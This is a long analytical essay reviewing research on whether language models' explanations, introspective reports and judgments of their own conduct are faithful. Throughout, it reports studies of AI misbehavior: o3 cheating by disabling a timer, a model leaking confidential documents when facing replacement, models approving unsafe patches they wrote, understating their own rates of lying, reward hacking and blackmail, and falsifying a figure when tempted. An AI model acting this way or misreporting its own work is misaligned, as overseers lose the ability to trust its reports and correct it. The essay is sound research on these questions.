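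Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs. Each drug was low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stuck to the treatment. The model picked a drug and named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. These estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the model named the attribute estimated to be most influential only 61.0% of the time.

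The 61.0% figure makes the models look worse than they were. The researchers identified the most influential attribute from the choice they predicted the model would make, but in about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option. A model that picked one drug for its safety will not name an attribute that favors the other drug. When Freedman and Toni used the models' actual choices instead, the named attribute differed from the estimated one in 42% of the closest calls but only 11% of the clearest cases.

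But a model did not need much self-knowledge to name the right attribute. It could see both drugs, and the one it chose usually had only one or two advantages over the other. An outsider who named one of those advantages at random would be right more than half the time.

The best evidence that some stated reasons were wrong comes from changing the descriptions. Freedman and Toni removed each attribute in turn in 314 cases where the named and estimated attributes differed. Removing the estimated attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The stated reason therefore often made a difference even in these cases, but another attribute usually mattered more.

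### Carrying the 1

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more complete mismatch. The company's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

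Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to learn to do the arithmetic in its own way. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves with shared beliefs about why anyone would act as they did. There is less reason to expect the model's explanation to be right, because people are at least applying beliefs about people to themselves, while the model applied an account of how people add to a system that adds differently.

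The example has limits. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a method that leads to 95, and carrying the 1 correctly answers that request. The technique for examining the model also captures only a fraction of its computation, so the real process may be more complicated than two pathways.

A case from the same research fits the definition of post hoc rationalization more closely. When the researchers gave Claude a hard math problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. A reader would think Claude had used those steps to find the answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity did include the intermediate step it wrote down, so its written reasoning was accurate.

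Language model agents also keep reasoning after they have settled on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model favored at successive points in its reasoning trace. The preference usually settled around the middle, so much of the reasoning came too late to determine the choice.

That later reasoning may still have served to check the decision, as a person might do before acting on a choice she has already made. Words related to checking became 3.7 times as frequent after the preference settled. The earlier reasoning was not just for show, since the favored action changed six times on average before it settled. But a consideration that first appears late in a trace is not good evidence of what led to the action.

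### Accurate reports without a transcript

Some models can describe how they choose without having past choices to look back at. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The researchers randomly assigned each character weights for five attributes, so Macbeth might care a lot about natural light and prefer low ceilings. The training examples showed 50 choices per character that followed from these weights, but never the weights themselves.

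The researchers then asked the models, in a new conversation, how heavily they would weigh each attribute when choosing for a character. The answers correlated with the weights the models actually used at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense about condos. Without this training, the original models' answers correlated with the same weights at only .10 and −.01.

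Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the average of .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. For new characters such as Jean Valjean, whose tastes the models had to infer, the correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70.

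These models could not have been re-reading their choices, because no choices were in the context. But the researchers do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself that way, without anything like introspection when it answers. The reports also describe how the model generally chooses for Macbeth, and they could be accurate even if the model could not report what it had represented while making one particular choice.

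The comparison with the original models is also weaker than the one Morris and colleagues made with people, because the original models had never seen the characters' choices. A fairer comparison would use a second model that had studied all the choices and tried to work out the weights.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict how each one would answer for a slightly different patient, with or without seeing its explanation. The explanations improved predictions for every model, eliminating a net 11% to 37% of the wrong ones. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were more capable.

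This is good evidence that models' explanations contain some information about the models that an outsider would miss. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers switched the men and women, it chose to swerve. Gender seems to have mattered more than the principle, though the researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so the change may be partly due to chance.

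A person who gave that explanation might be hiding an embarrassing preference, perhaps even from herself, but the wider results do not suggest that this was the models' usual problem. Mayne and colleagues found that the facts most associated with misleading explanations were mostly ordinary ones. In questions about income, for instance, education and occupation were more strongly associated with misleading explanations than sex or race. The models apparently had difficulty describing how they used the facts that mattered most.

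### What kind of question gets an accurate answer

These experiments show that models can give a fluent but false account of how they reached an answer. They also show that a model's reports about itself are sometimes more than guesses an outsider could make. The pattern is similar in the human research, where people gave accurate reports about the listed attributes of homes but not about the position of the stockings.

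The same distinction may explain much of the difference between models' good and bad reports. Plunkett and colleagues named the attributes in their questions, and the models only had to say how much each one mattered. In the addition example, the model had to describe the process itself, and the ready-made description in human writing was wrong. Nobody has tested both kinds of report on the same model, so this remains a guess.

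The wording of a question can also affect what models report. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published study, asked two Claude models to estimate quantities such as the population of Senegal after reading a misleading figure. When asked what in the prompt could bias the estimate, the models named the figure almost 100% of the time, whether or not it had affected their answers. When asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named it only 5% to 9% of the time. In response to this second question, they named the figure in 41.7% of the trials in which their estimate had moved substantially toward it, compared with 4.5% of the others. The first group had only 24 trials, but the difference is large.

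The models were right that a misleading figure can bias an estimate, but their answer did not show whether this figure had biased theirs.

Asking a model to explain a decision may also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives this as one reason to doubt that models' explanations are faithful. The Claude study found some evidence of it, since the misleading figure had less effect when the models also had to list possible influences. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model makes a decision the same way when it must also explain it.

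## Can a model's later answer reveal what it represented when it acted?

If a model outputs "I knew this was cheating when I wrote it", that answer is a claim about the earlier computation that produced the cheating. It can be evidence about that computation only if information from the computation can affect the answer.

### Two routes to the same words

A language model passes every token in its context through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token's activations, a long list of numbers, hold what the model has computed about it so far. A mechanism called attention lets the model use the activations of earlier tokens, but not later ones, when it processes each token. The software keeps what attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

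Suppose a model writes code that switches off a timer, and the user then asks, "Is that what I wanted?" The model might draw on its activations from when it wrote the code. If these represented the code as a way to fool the timer, attention could carry that information into the answer. The model might instead judge the text afresh, comparing the request with the code as an outside reader would. Either process can produce the answer "no", and a model can combine them.

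Only the first route can make the answer evidence that the model recognized, when it acted, that the user would object. Even then, the model might draw on an earlier state that represents what the code does, and work out that the user would object only when it answers.

### What the transcript keeps

A person's memory of an act is separate from any written record of it, and later events can change that memory, as they did for the students who forgot that they had ever supported busing. A chat model usually has no such separate memory. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examined the places where a chat assistant could keep information during a conversation. The model's weights are the same for every user and do not change as it talks. The cache contains only what the model computes from the text, so if the software deletes the cache and the model reads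 the same text again, it recomputes the same states, apart from rounding errors.

A user therefore cannot change these states by arguing with the model afterward, though the argument may change what the model says about them. The states are also less personal than a memory, because a second copy of the model, given exactly the same text, would compute the same states without having done the task and could report on them just as well.

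Removing text from a model's context also removes the states the model computed on that text. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that many systems delete a model's reasoning at the end of each turn, although newer interfaces from OpenAI and Anthropic can keep it. Suppose a model wrote in its reasoning that the user would hate a shortcut, and then took the shortcut. After the reasoning is deleted, the model recomputes its states on the shortcut without it. If the model recognized the problem only while reasoning, no trace of that recognition may remain when it answers later. The model can still say "I knew", but it would be inferring this from the shortcut.

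A new session loses more of the original states. If the user pastes in the old transcript, the model processes it as user-supplied text that follows different instructions, so its states will differ somewhat from those it had when it acted. Without the transcript, the model can only guess what it would probably have done. A different model can also read the transcript, but it computes its own states rather than recovering the original model's.

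### A number nobody chose

Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In this game, one player thinks of a five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number every time, but in each game its scores began to contradict one another between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its scores or said it had forgotten the number.

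Consistent scores would not have proved that the model had a number. In simulations, Kocakir and Ugurdag compared an honest host with one that had no number but always gave a score that fit at least one number not yet ruled out. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

Yakov Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested secret choices more directly in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run contained the same text, so each model was in the same state in every run and could not have chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet when Shkolnikov asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers across runs were scattered over the ten options.

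In another version, the context stated the secret choice, as in "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. When Shkolnikov asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models got it right in all 160 cases, so they could use a secret choice when the context contained one.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice or reason as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. Other researchers had asked models about a secret at several points in a game, found that the answers drifted, and concluded that the models' beliefs were changing. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no secret and almost none when there was one.

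This argument applies only partly to cheating. It rules out a secret choice because the choice would have to differ between runs that are identical up to that point. Recognition of a rule, however, could be the same in every run. Someone who thinks of 7 whenever you ask for a number has still thought of 7, and a model might likewise represent switching off the timer as cheating every time it writes such code. The recognition would then be part of the state that the runs share.

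Models seem to have the same plans across runs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. The post-trained version returned to the same topics far more often than the pretrained-only version. G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model settles on a topic before writing its first word.

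The secret-choice experiment shows that a model can report an earlier choice when it never made one, so a model that cheated without recognizing it might also say later that it had known. The experiment does not show that o3 failed to recognize its cheating.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on earlier states by changing the states and leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, using a method called concept injection. To get a model's pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations on a text that doesn't mention bread makes the model represent bread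 there.

In one experiment, Lindsey asked models to read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and say what word came to mind. Lindsey then put a random word, such as "bread", in the models' turn as if they had said it, which is called a prefill. When asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", the models usually answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

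Lindsey then injected the matching pattern into the model's activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. The transcript stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. In one example it said it had meant the word and invented a plausible reason why the sentence had brought it to mind. In another it began to justify "bread", then seemed to notice that its justification was strange and backed away from it.

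Lindsey tried this on 50 pairs of sentences and words and added two controls. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, so a disturbance alone does not explain the result. Injecting the matching pattern after the word, while the model was reading the question, did not have a similar effect. The result therefore depended on the pattern being present before the word appeared.

In both Lindsey's experiment and the choice blindness experiments by Johansson and his colleagues, subjects accepted choices they had not made and gave reasons for them. Johansson and his colleagues changed only the record of the choice, while Lindsey changed only the nearest thing the model had to a memory of it.

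### Grounding and internality

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. Third, the state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. A report would fail this criterion if the model inferred from its own odd replies that something was wrong with it. Fourth, the model must have represented the state as its own before putting it into words. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate that this fourth criterion was met.

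If o3 said "no" because it compared its plan with the user's request, its answer was accurate but not internal. An answer can also be accurate without being grounded, as in Lindsey's example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network most language models use, because its training taught it to say so.

The prefill experiment is good evidence for grounding and internality, because changing the model's earlier internal states changed its answer even though the words stayed the same. But it also shows that manipulating those states can lead the model to explain its output incorrectly. Its answer correctly implied that something in it had represented bread before the word appeared, but incorrectly gave this as the reason the word was there. The model confabulated that reason, since the injected pattern didn't contain one.

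The result could also mean that the model ignored any earlier intention and worked out again what word the sentence suggested. The injection had changed the model's states on the sentence itself, so "bread" might then have seemed a natural reply. Lindsey did check that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not just overwritten the text. The effect was also strongest a little over halfway through the layers, which fits something more abstract than the words. Still, Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between consulting an earlier intention and working out the answer again, and the experiment does not place the model at either end.

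Lindsey also warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The results may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where nobody injects concepts into a model's activations.

### When does the model reach its verdict?

G. and Lindsey ran a follow-up to the prefill experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. The user asked the model to think of a food, and the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is". After finishing the answer, the model had to say whether someone had prefilled the beginning. It gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% in the five topic areas where short prefills worked reliably.

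The researchers then replaced the cached states on the user's message with those from a message that had asked for a description of haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell to 16% in one topic area and below 1% in the other four. They could also cause the opposite mistake, making the model wrongly report a prefill, by swapping in the haggis states when it had chosen its own food. This worked in all eight topic areas they tried, for at least one timing of the swap.

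The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model made the comparison when it had to report, rather than simply looking up a verdict it had reached while writing. Similarly, a model that condemns its own action could be comparing an earlier state with what it did and concluding only then that the action was wrong. Its answer would draw on that earlier state, but it would not be a report that the model recognized the wrong when it acted.

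G. and Lindsey interpret the states on the user's message as the model's stored intention. But the model also uses these states to read the request. If it now reads the request as being about haggis, then judging afresh, it would find an answer about haggis normal and one about pizza suspicious. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when the model makes the comparison than about whether it remembers an intention.

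The researchers also found that when a prefilled opening departs from the topic the model would have chosen, the model becomes less certain in its predictions of the tokens that follow. This reaction seems to depend partly on an internal measure of how surprising the latest token is. But when they applied only the part of the swap that affected this measure, the verdict did not change, whereas the rest of the swap had the full effect.

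The model registered a mismatch as it wrote and later reported one, but what it registered did not cause the report. Similarly, a model could represent a conflict with the user's wishes while cheating and condemn the cheating afterward, yet it might have given the same condemnation without that earlier representation.

### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Outside researchers cannot inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the work on models with public weights.

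Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closest to testing a report about the past. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped injecting it before they asked about it. The text of that exchange was fixed, so it contained no clue about the injection. At first the model almost never reported an injection. But when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of a "yes" answer was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

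The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen, the researchers also saw a strong "yes" in the later layers that faded just before the output. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore still have information about an earlier state.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that such denials may occur because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction that Google's Gemma 3 27B uses to refuse requests, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The version of Gemma with only pretraining claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected, so it did not outperform the post-trained version.

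Even if a model detects something, it may not be able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen, one of the two, named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

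If self-condemnations work like this, a model might detect that something about an action was unusual and then give "it was dishonest" as the most likely explanation. This is speculative, because an injected pattern is a much stranger disturbance than a broken rule.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injections specifically. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd.

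Singh and colleagues also argue that using an internal state is different from representing it as one's own. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number became too large. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but nobody would call it self-awareness. Requiring a model to represent the state as its own is a demanding standard. A developer who only wants to know whether a model recognized its cheating might be satisfied with such a rule, but would still need to know what makes the number large.

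Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, suggest that detecting an injection may also be easier than it looks. They injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's later activations. In a fully pretrained model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model itself 89.6%. But the classifier also beat chance in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, so finding it is little evidence that a model can report subtler states. Representing a plan as against the user's wishes is presumably one of those subtler states.

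### Disowning text in newer models

Wang and colleagues inserted text without altering the models' activations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its usual preference, depending on the insertion method, and never disowned unaltered text. With the most helpful prompt, it recognized 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

When the inserted turns showed an AI behaving badly, Opus 4.5 correctly said in 88% of cases that they were not its own. The researchers had no examples of the model itself behaving that badly, so they could not check whether it would have disowned those too. It may have relied on a belief that it would never do such things. In tests on ordinary programming work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful attempts.

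The models also used clues that had nothing to do with remembering. In one test, the software added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the messages were not its own. An outside reader who could see the tags would have had the same clue.

### From "bread" to "I knew"

A model's self-reports can improve without becoming better grounded in the states they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports can teach a model to rely on something that correlates with the internal state instead of on the state itself. The reports are then accurate as long as the correlation holds. Changing the internal state during training reduced the problem, because the model could no longer succeed by relying on the correlate.

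The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

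The prefill experiment also differs from a confession in that its concepts were single words, while a confession would involve a whole statement, such as "This plan goes against what the user wants." The 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* left open whether the method would work for whole statements.

The questions also differed, since Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say a word, while METR asked whether o3's plan fit the user's intention. o3 had written the plan itself, so with perfect access to its earlier intentions it might have said that it had meant every line. That answer would not have told METR whether o3, while writing those lines, had represented them as something the user would not want.

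## Do models judge their own conduct more leniently than the same conduct by others?

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions that appeared either as the model's own work or as text in a user's message. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

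People similarly judge their own conduct more leniently than the same conduct by others, but in Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment each person rated either their own choice or someone else's. Researchers can show a model the same action both as its own and as someone else's, which rules out differences between judges as an explanation.

### One patch, two verdicts

In one experiment, models wrote code patches for reported bugs and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Automated tests checked whether the patches worked. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the patch was in the model's own earlier turn when the user asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model gave the patch and the rating in one reply.

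The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guesser scores 0.5. On its own patches, GPT-5 scored 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore misranked about one pair in 100 when rating in a new conversation, and about one in nine when rating the patch in the same reply. The drop came mostly from broken patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

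Another test planted comments in the code telling the model to do something unsafe, such as run commands insecurely. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as the model's own work. We can't infer from this ratio how common approval was, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

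Individual ratings sometimes changed far more. In a simulated office, a model facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Some of these tests may exaggerate the bias because the researchers left out cases in which models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Models showed little leniency toward the harmful action in those cases.

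### What makes a model lenient?

Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues put insecure code in a user's message and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point. Moving the code to the model's own turn changed the ratings much more.

The position of the text does not fully explain the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two self-attributing formats and scored 0.99 in both. Across the coding tests, the bias was strongest when models rated their own work and often vanished when another model was the real author, so the researchers suspect that models somehow recognize what they wrote. In a set of harmful computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions.

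A person who wants to think well of herself has a reason to be lenient as soon as she learns that an act was hers. The models did not become more lenient when told that an act was theirs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that they were protecting a self-image, because the text appeared in a user's message and the models may not have accepted the claim that they wrote it.

A more ordinary explanation is that models learn to write consistent text. Someone who has just offered a fix without reservations seldom then calls it broken, so a high rating is the likely continuation. This would explain why it matters that the patch appears in the model's own turn, but not why the bias is weaker for another model's patch. Nobody has identified the mechanism.

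In Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment, people stopped judging themselves leniently when they had to remember digits, which suggests that excusing themselves took mental effort. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code and found no consistent effect on the bias. More reasoning is not the exact opposite of remembering digits, but the result gives no sign that the model first condemns its act and then works out an excuse.

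### Models that are hard on themselves

The stated role can matter more when the facts are ambiguous. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote up 200 failures that could be blamed on either an AI agent or something outside it, such as vague instructions. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose one cause each time.

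In 31% of failures involving two AI agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed outside causes when it took the agent's role but blamed the agent when it took the auditor's role. It did the reverse in 8%. GPT-5.1's judgments changed with its role much less often in failures involving a human user. The corresponding rates were 5% and 1%, and it blamed the agent in both roles in the other 94%.

All six models blamed the agent from both points of view more often when the other party was a human user than when it was another AI. The cases with human users involved different failures from the cases with AIs, so the agents may have deserved more blame in them. But if models tend to take the blame when dealing with people, a confession to a user is less informative.

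Models are not always lenient when grading their own answers either. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 approved 88% of its own answers on one test, while other models approved 97% of them. GPT-4o approved all of its own answers, while other models approved 92%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama models underrated their own answers, while GPT, Claude and Mistral models showed little or no bias in their own favor. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave its own assessments of merchant risk nearly the same scores as human experts did.

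The figures from *RefusalBench* compare different judges, so a model that is strict with everyone would look self-critical. Khullar and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of an action in its own turn with its ratings of the same action presented elsewhere, and found self-attribution bias in models including Claude Sonnet 4. A model can therefore judge its own answers more strictly than its peers do and still be more lenient when an action appears in its own turn.

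### Predicting one's own behavior

Models also predict that they would behave better than they actually do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, on topics such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones. They ran the larger models both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

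One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct exam answer because a user insisted on a different one. The researchers measured this rate for each subject, such as law or physics, and correlated it with the model's predictions. The correlation is positive, up to a maximum of 1, if the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behavior averaged 0.04 across the evaluations, so the predictions gave almost no indication of where they would behave worse. Showing them the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24, which is still weak. In a single evaluation, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that the predictions accounted for about 6% of the variation in behavior.

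Self-knowledge did not explain this improvement either. Models that saw the same questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do scored 0.28, a difference that could easily be chance. The average of other models' predictions about *themselves* did better still, at 0.35. The predictions seemed to capture something about how AI systems behave, but little about how the models differed from one another.

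The models predicted less bad behavior when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the gap averaged 15 percentage points, or 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating. But they had committed in advance to the prediction that models would understate their real rates of harmful behavior, and they did. In a test where an agent under pressure could use a forbidden tool, models understated their rates by an average of 42 points.

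A model might give such answers because it knows its faults and hides them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique meant to make admissions easier, in which the model reports how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. In early tests on the six smaller models, the answers did not correlate with behavior. This is some evidence against hidden self-knowledge, though the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

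This evidence concerns models' predictions about their behavior, not their judgments of past actions. o3 could examine its plan when METR asked whether the plan fit the user's intention, while a model that says "I would never do that" has no action to examine. Poor predictions therefore don't show that a model will misjudge a transcript, but they are a better reason to doubt general claims that may accompany a confession, such as "I wouldn't normally do this."

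### Condemning someone else's inference

Self-serving leniency is one kind of hypocrisy. Another is condemning others for reasoning the same way one does oneself, which Cao and colleagues found in a 2019 experiment on people. Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiment with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*.

The model first read about a man and a woman at an airline, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. It estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then revised the estimate after reading that one of them had talked to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and the model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice.

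Both models had first assumed that the man was more likely to be the pilot. Yet GPT-4o's median rating of Person X was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1. People's medians were between 3 and 4. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human hypocrisy and exaggerate it.

But the models had not made Person X's inference. In a separate experiment about a doctor and a nurse, both models answered at least 99% of the time that no nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, and the man and the woman are equally likely to be one. The models' low ratings for accuracy therefore follow from their answers about nurses. The human participants tended to think that some nurses do perform surgery, so the charge of inconsistency applies more to them.

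Vitali and Banaji discuss a different objection, that the models may have assumed Person X was prejudiced. They reply that, whatever the reason, the models condemned a conclusion like the one they had just reached. This reply depends on the two conclusions being alike. The models also never rated their own estimate about the pilot, so we don't know whether they would have judged it more leniently.

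### Saying and doing

Earlier researchers used "moral hypocrisy" more loosely. Nunes and colleagues (2024) applied it to gaps between a model's abstract principles and its judgments of particular cases, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models classic moral dilemmas and found that some defended fairly conventional choices with lofty universal principles. For most of the models, though, the reasons broadly matched the choices.

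What models say they would do can also match what they judge to be right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. The models usually said that reporting the crime was right and that they would report it themselves, but they expected people to protect those close to them. The study did not test whether the models would actually report anyone, and Blandfort and Pawar's results are a reason not to assume that they would.

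Batson's experiments compared people's standards with their choices. The nearest test on models is in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B answered that she should report the true figure. When told "You are Dana" and asked to reply with only the letter of an option, it chose the option to report 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

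In 19% of the scenarios selected because they at least sometimes tempted OLMo, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong, compared with about 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation. This difference was barely distinguishable from chance, but it was clear on a more sensitive measure based on the probabilities the model gave each option. A model from Meta also acted against its own judgment more when tempted. Tulu 3, which started from the same pretrained weights as the Meta model but had different post-training, showed no detectable effect.

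Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes an agent that takes an action it can say is wrong from one that does not know better. The experiment does not quite show that OLMo is the first kind, because OLMo judged and acted in separate conversations and reasoned only before judging. It may have picked the letter without considering whether 29 minutes was dishonest.

When the model had to reason about the stakes before acting, its choices came closer to its own judgments. Batson's mirror had a similar effect on people who flipped the coin. In both cases, it is unclear whether the subject had been ignoring the standard it then applied or the standard had not come up.

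### What a verdict against the bias is worth

If a model is lenient toward its own work, its negative judgments of that work seem more credible, much as courts give weight to admissions that damage the speaker. How much more credible they are depends on which negative judgments the leniency prevents.

Suppose a model reading patches in a new conversation condemns 90 of 100 broken patches and 10 of 100 working ones. A condemnation is then nine times as likely for a broken patch as for a working one. Now suppose the same patches appear as the model's own, and it condemns only 60 of the broken ones and 2 of the working ones. The ratio rises to 30, so a condemnation is much stronger evidence that a patch is broken. But if the model is more lenient only toward the broken patches, condemning 60 of them and still 10 of the working ones, the ratio falls to six.

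Khullar and colleagues do not report the counts needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which is worrying. But ratings of working patches also rose somewhat, so mistaken condemnations probably became rarer too. We can reasonably treat a condemnation that goes against a known leniency as somewhat more informative, without assuming that the gain is large.

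The effect on approval is clearer. In both invented cases, the model now approves 40 broken patches instead of 10, so its approval is weaker evidence that a patch works. For the same reason, a model's claim that its cheating was allowed deserves less trust if the model is known to be lenient, though the claim may still be true.

This may not apply to o3, which was not among the ten models and whose leniency is unknown. Other pressures may also push models toward condemning themselves. Models often give in when a user objects, and post-training may have rewarded admissions. Where these pressures are stronger than the leniency, a model's condemnation of its own work is less informative than the same verdict on someone else's work.

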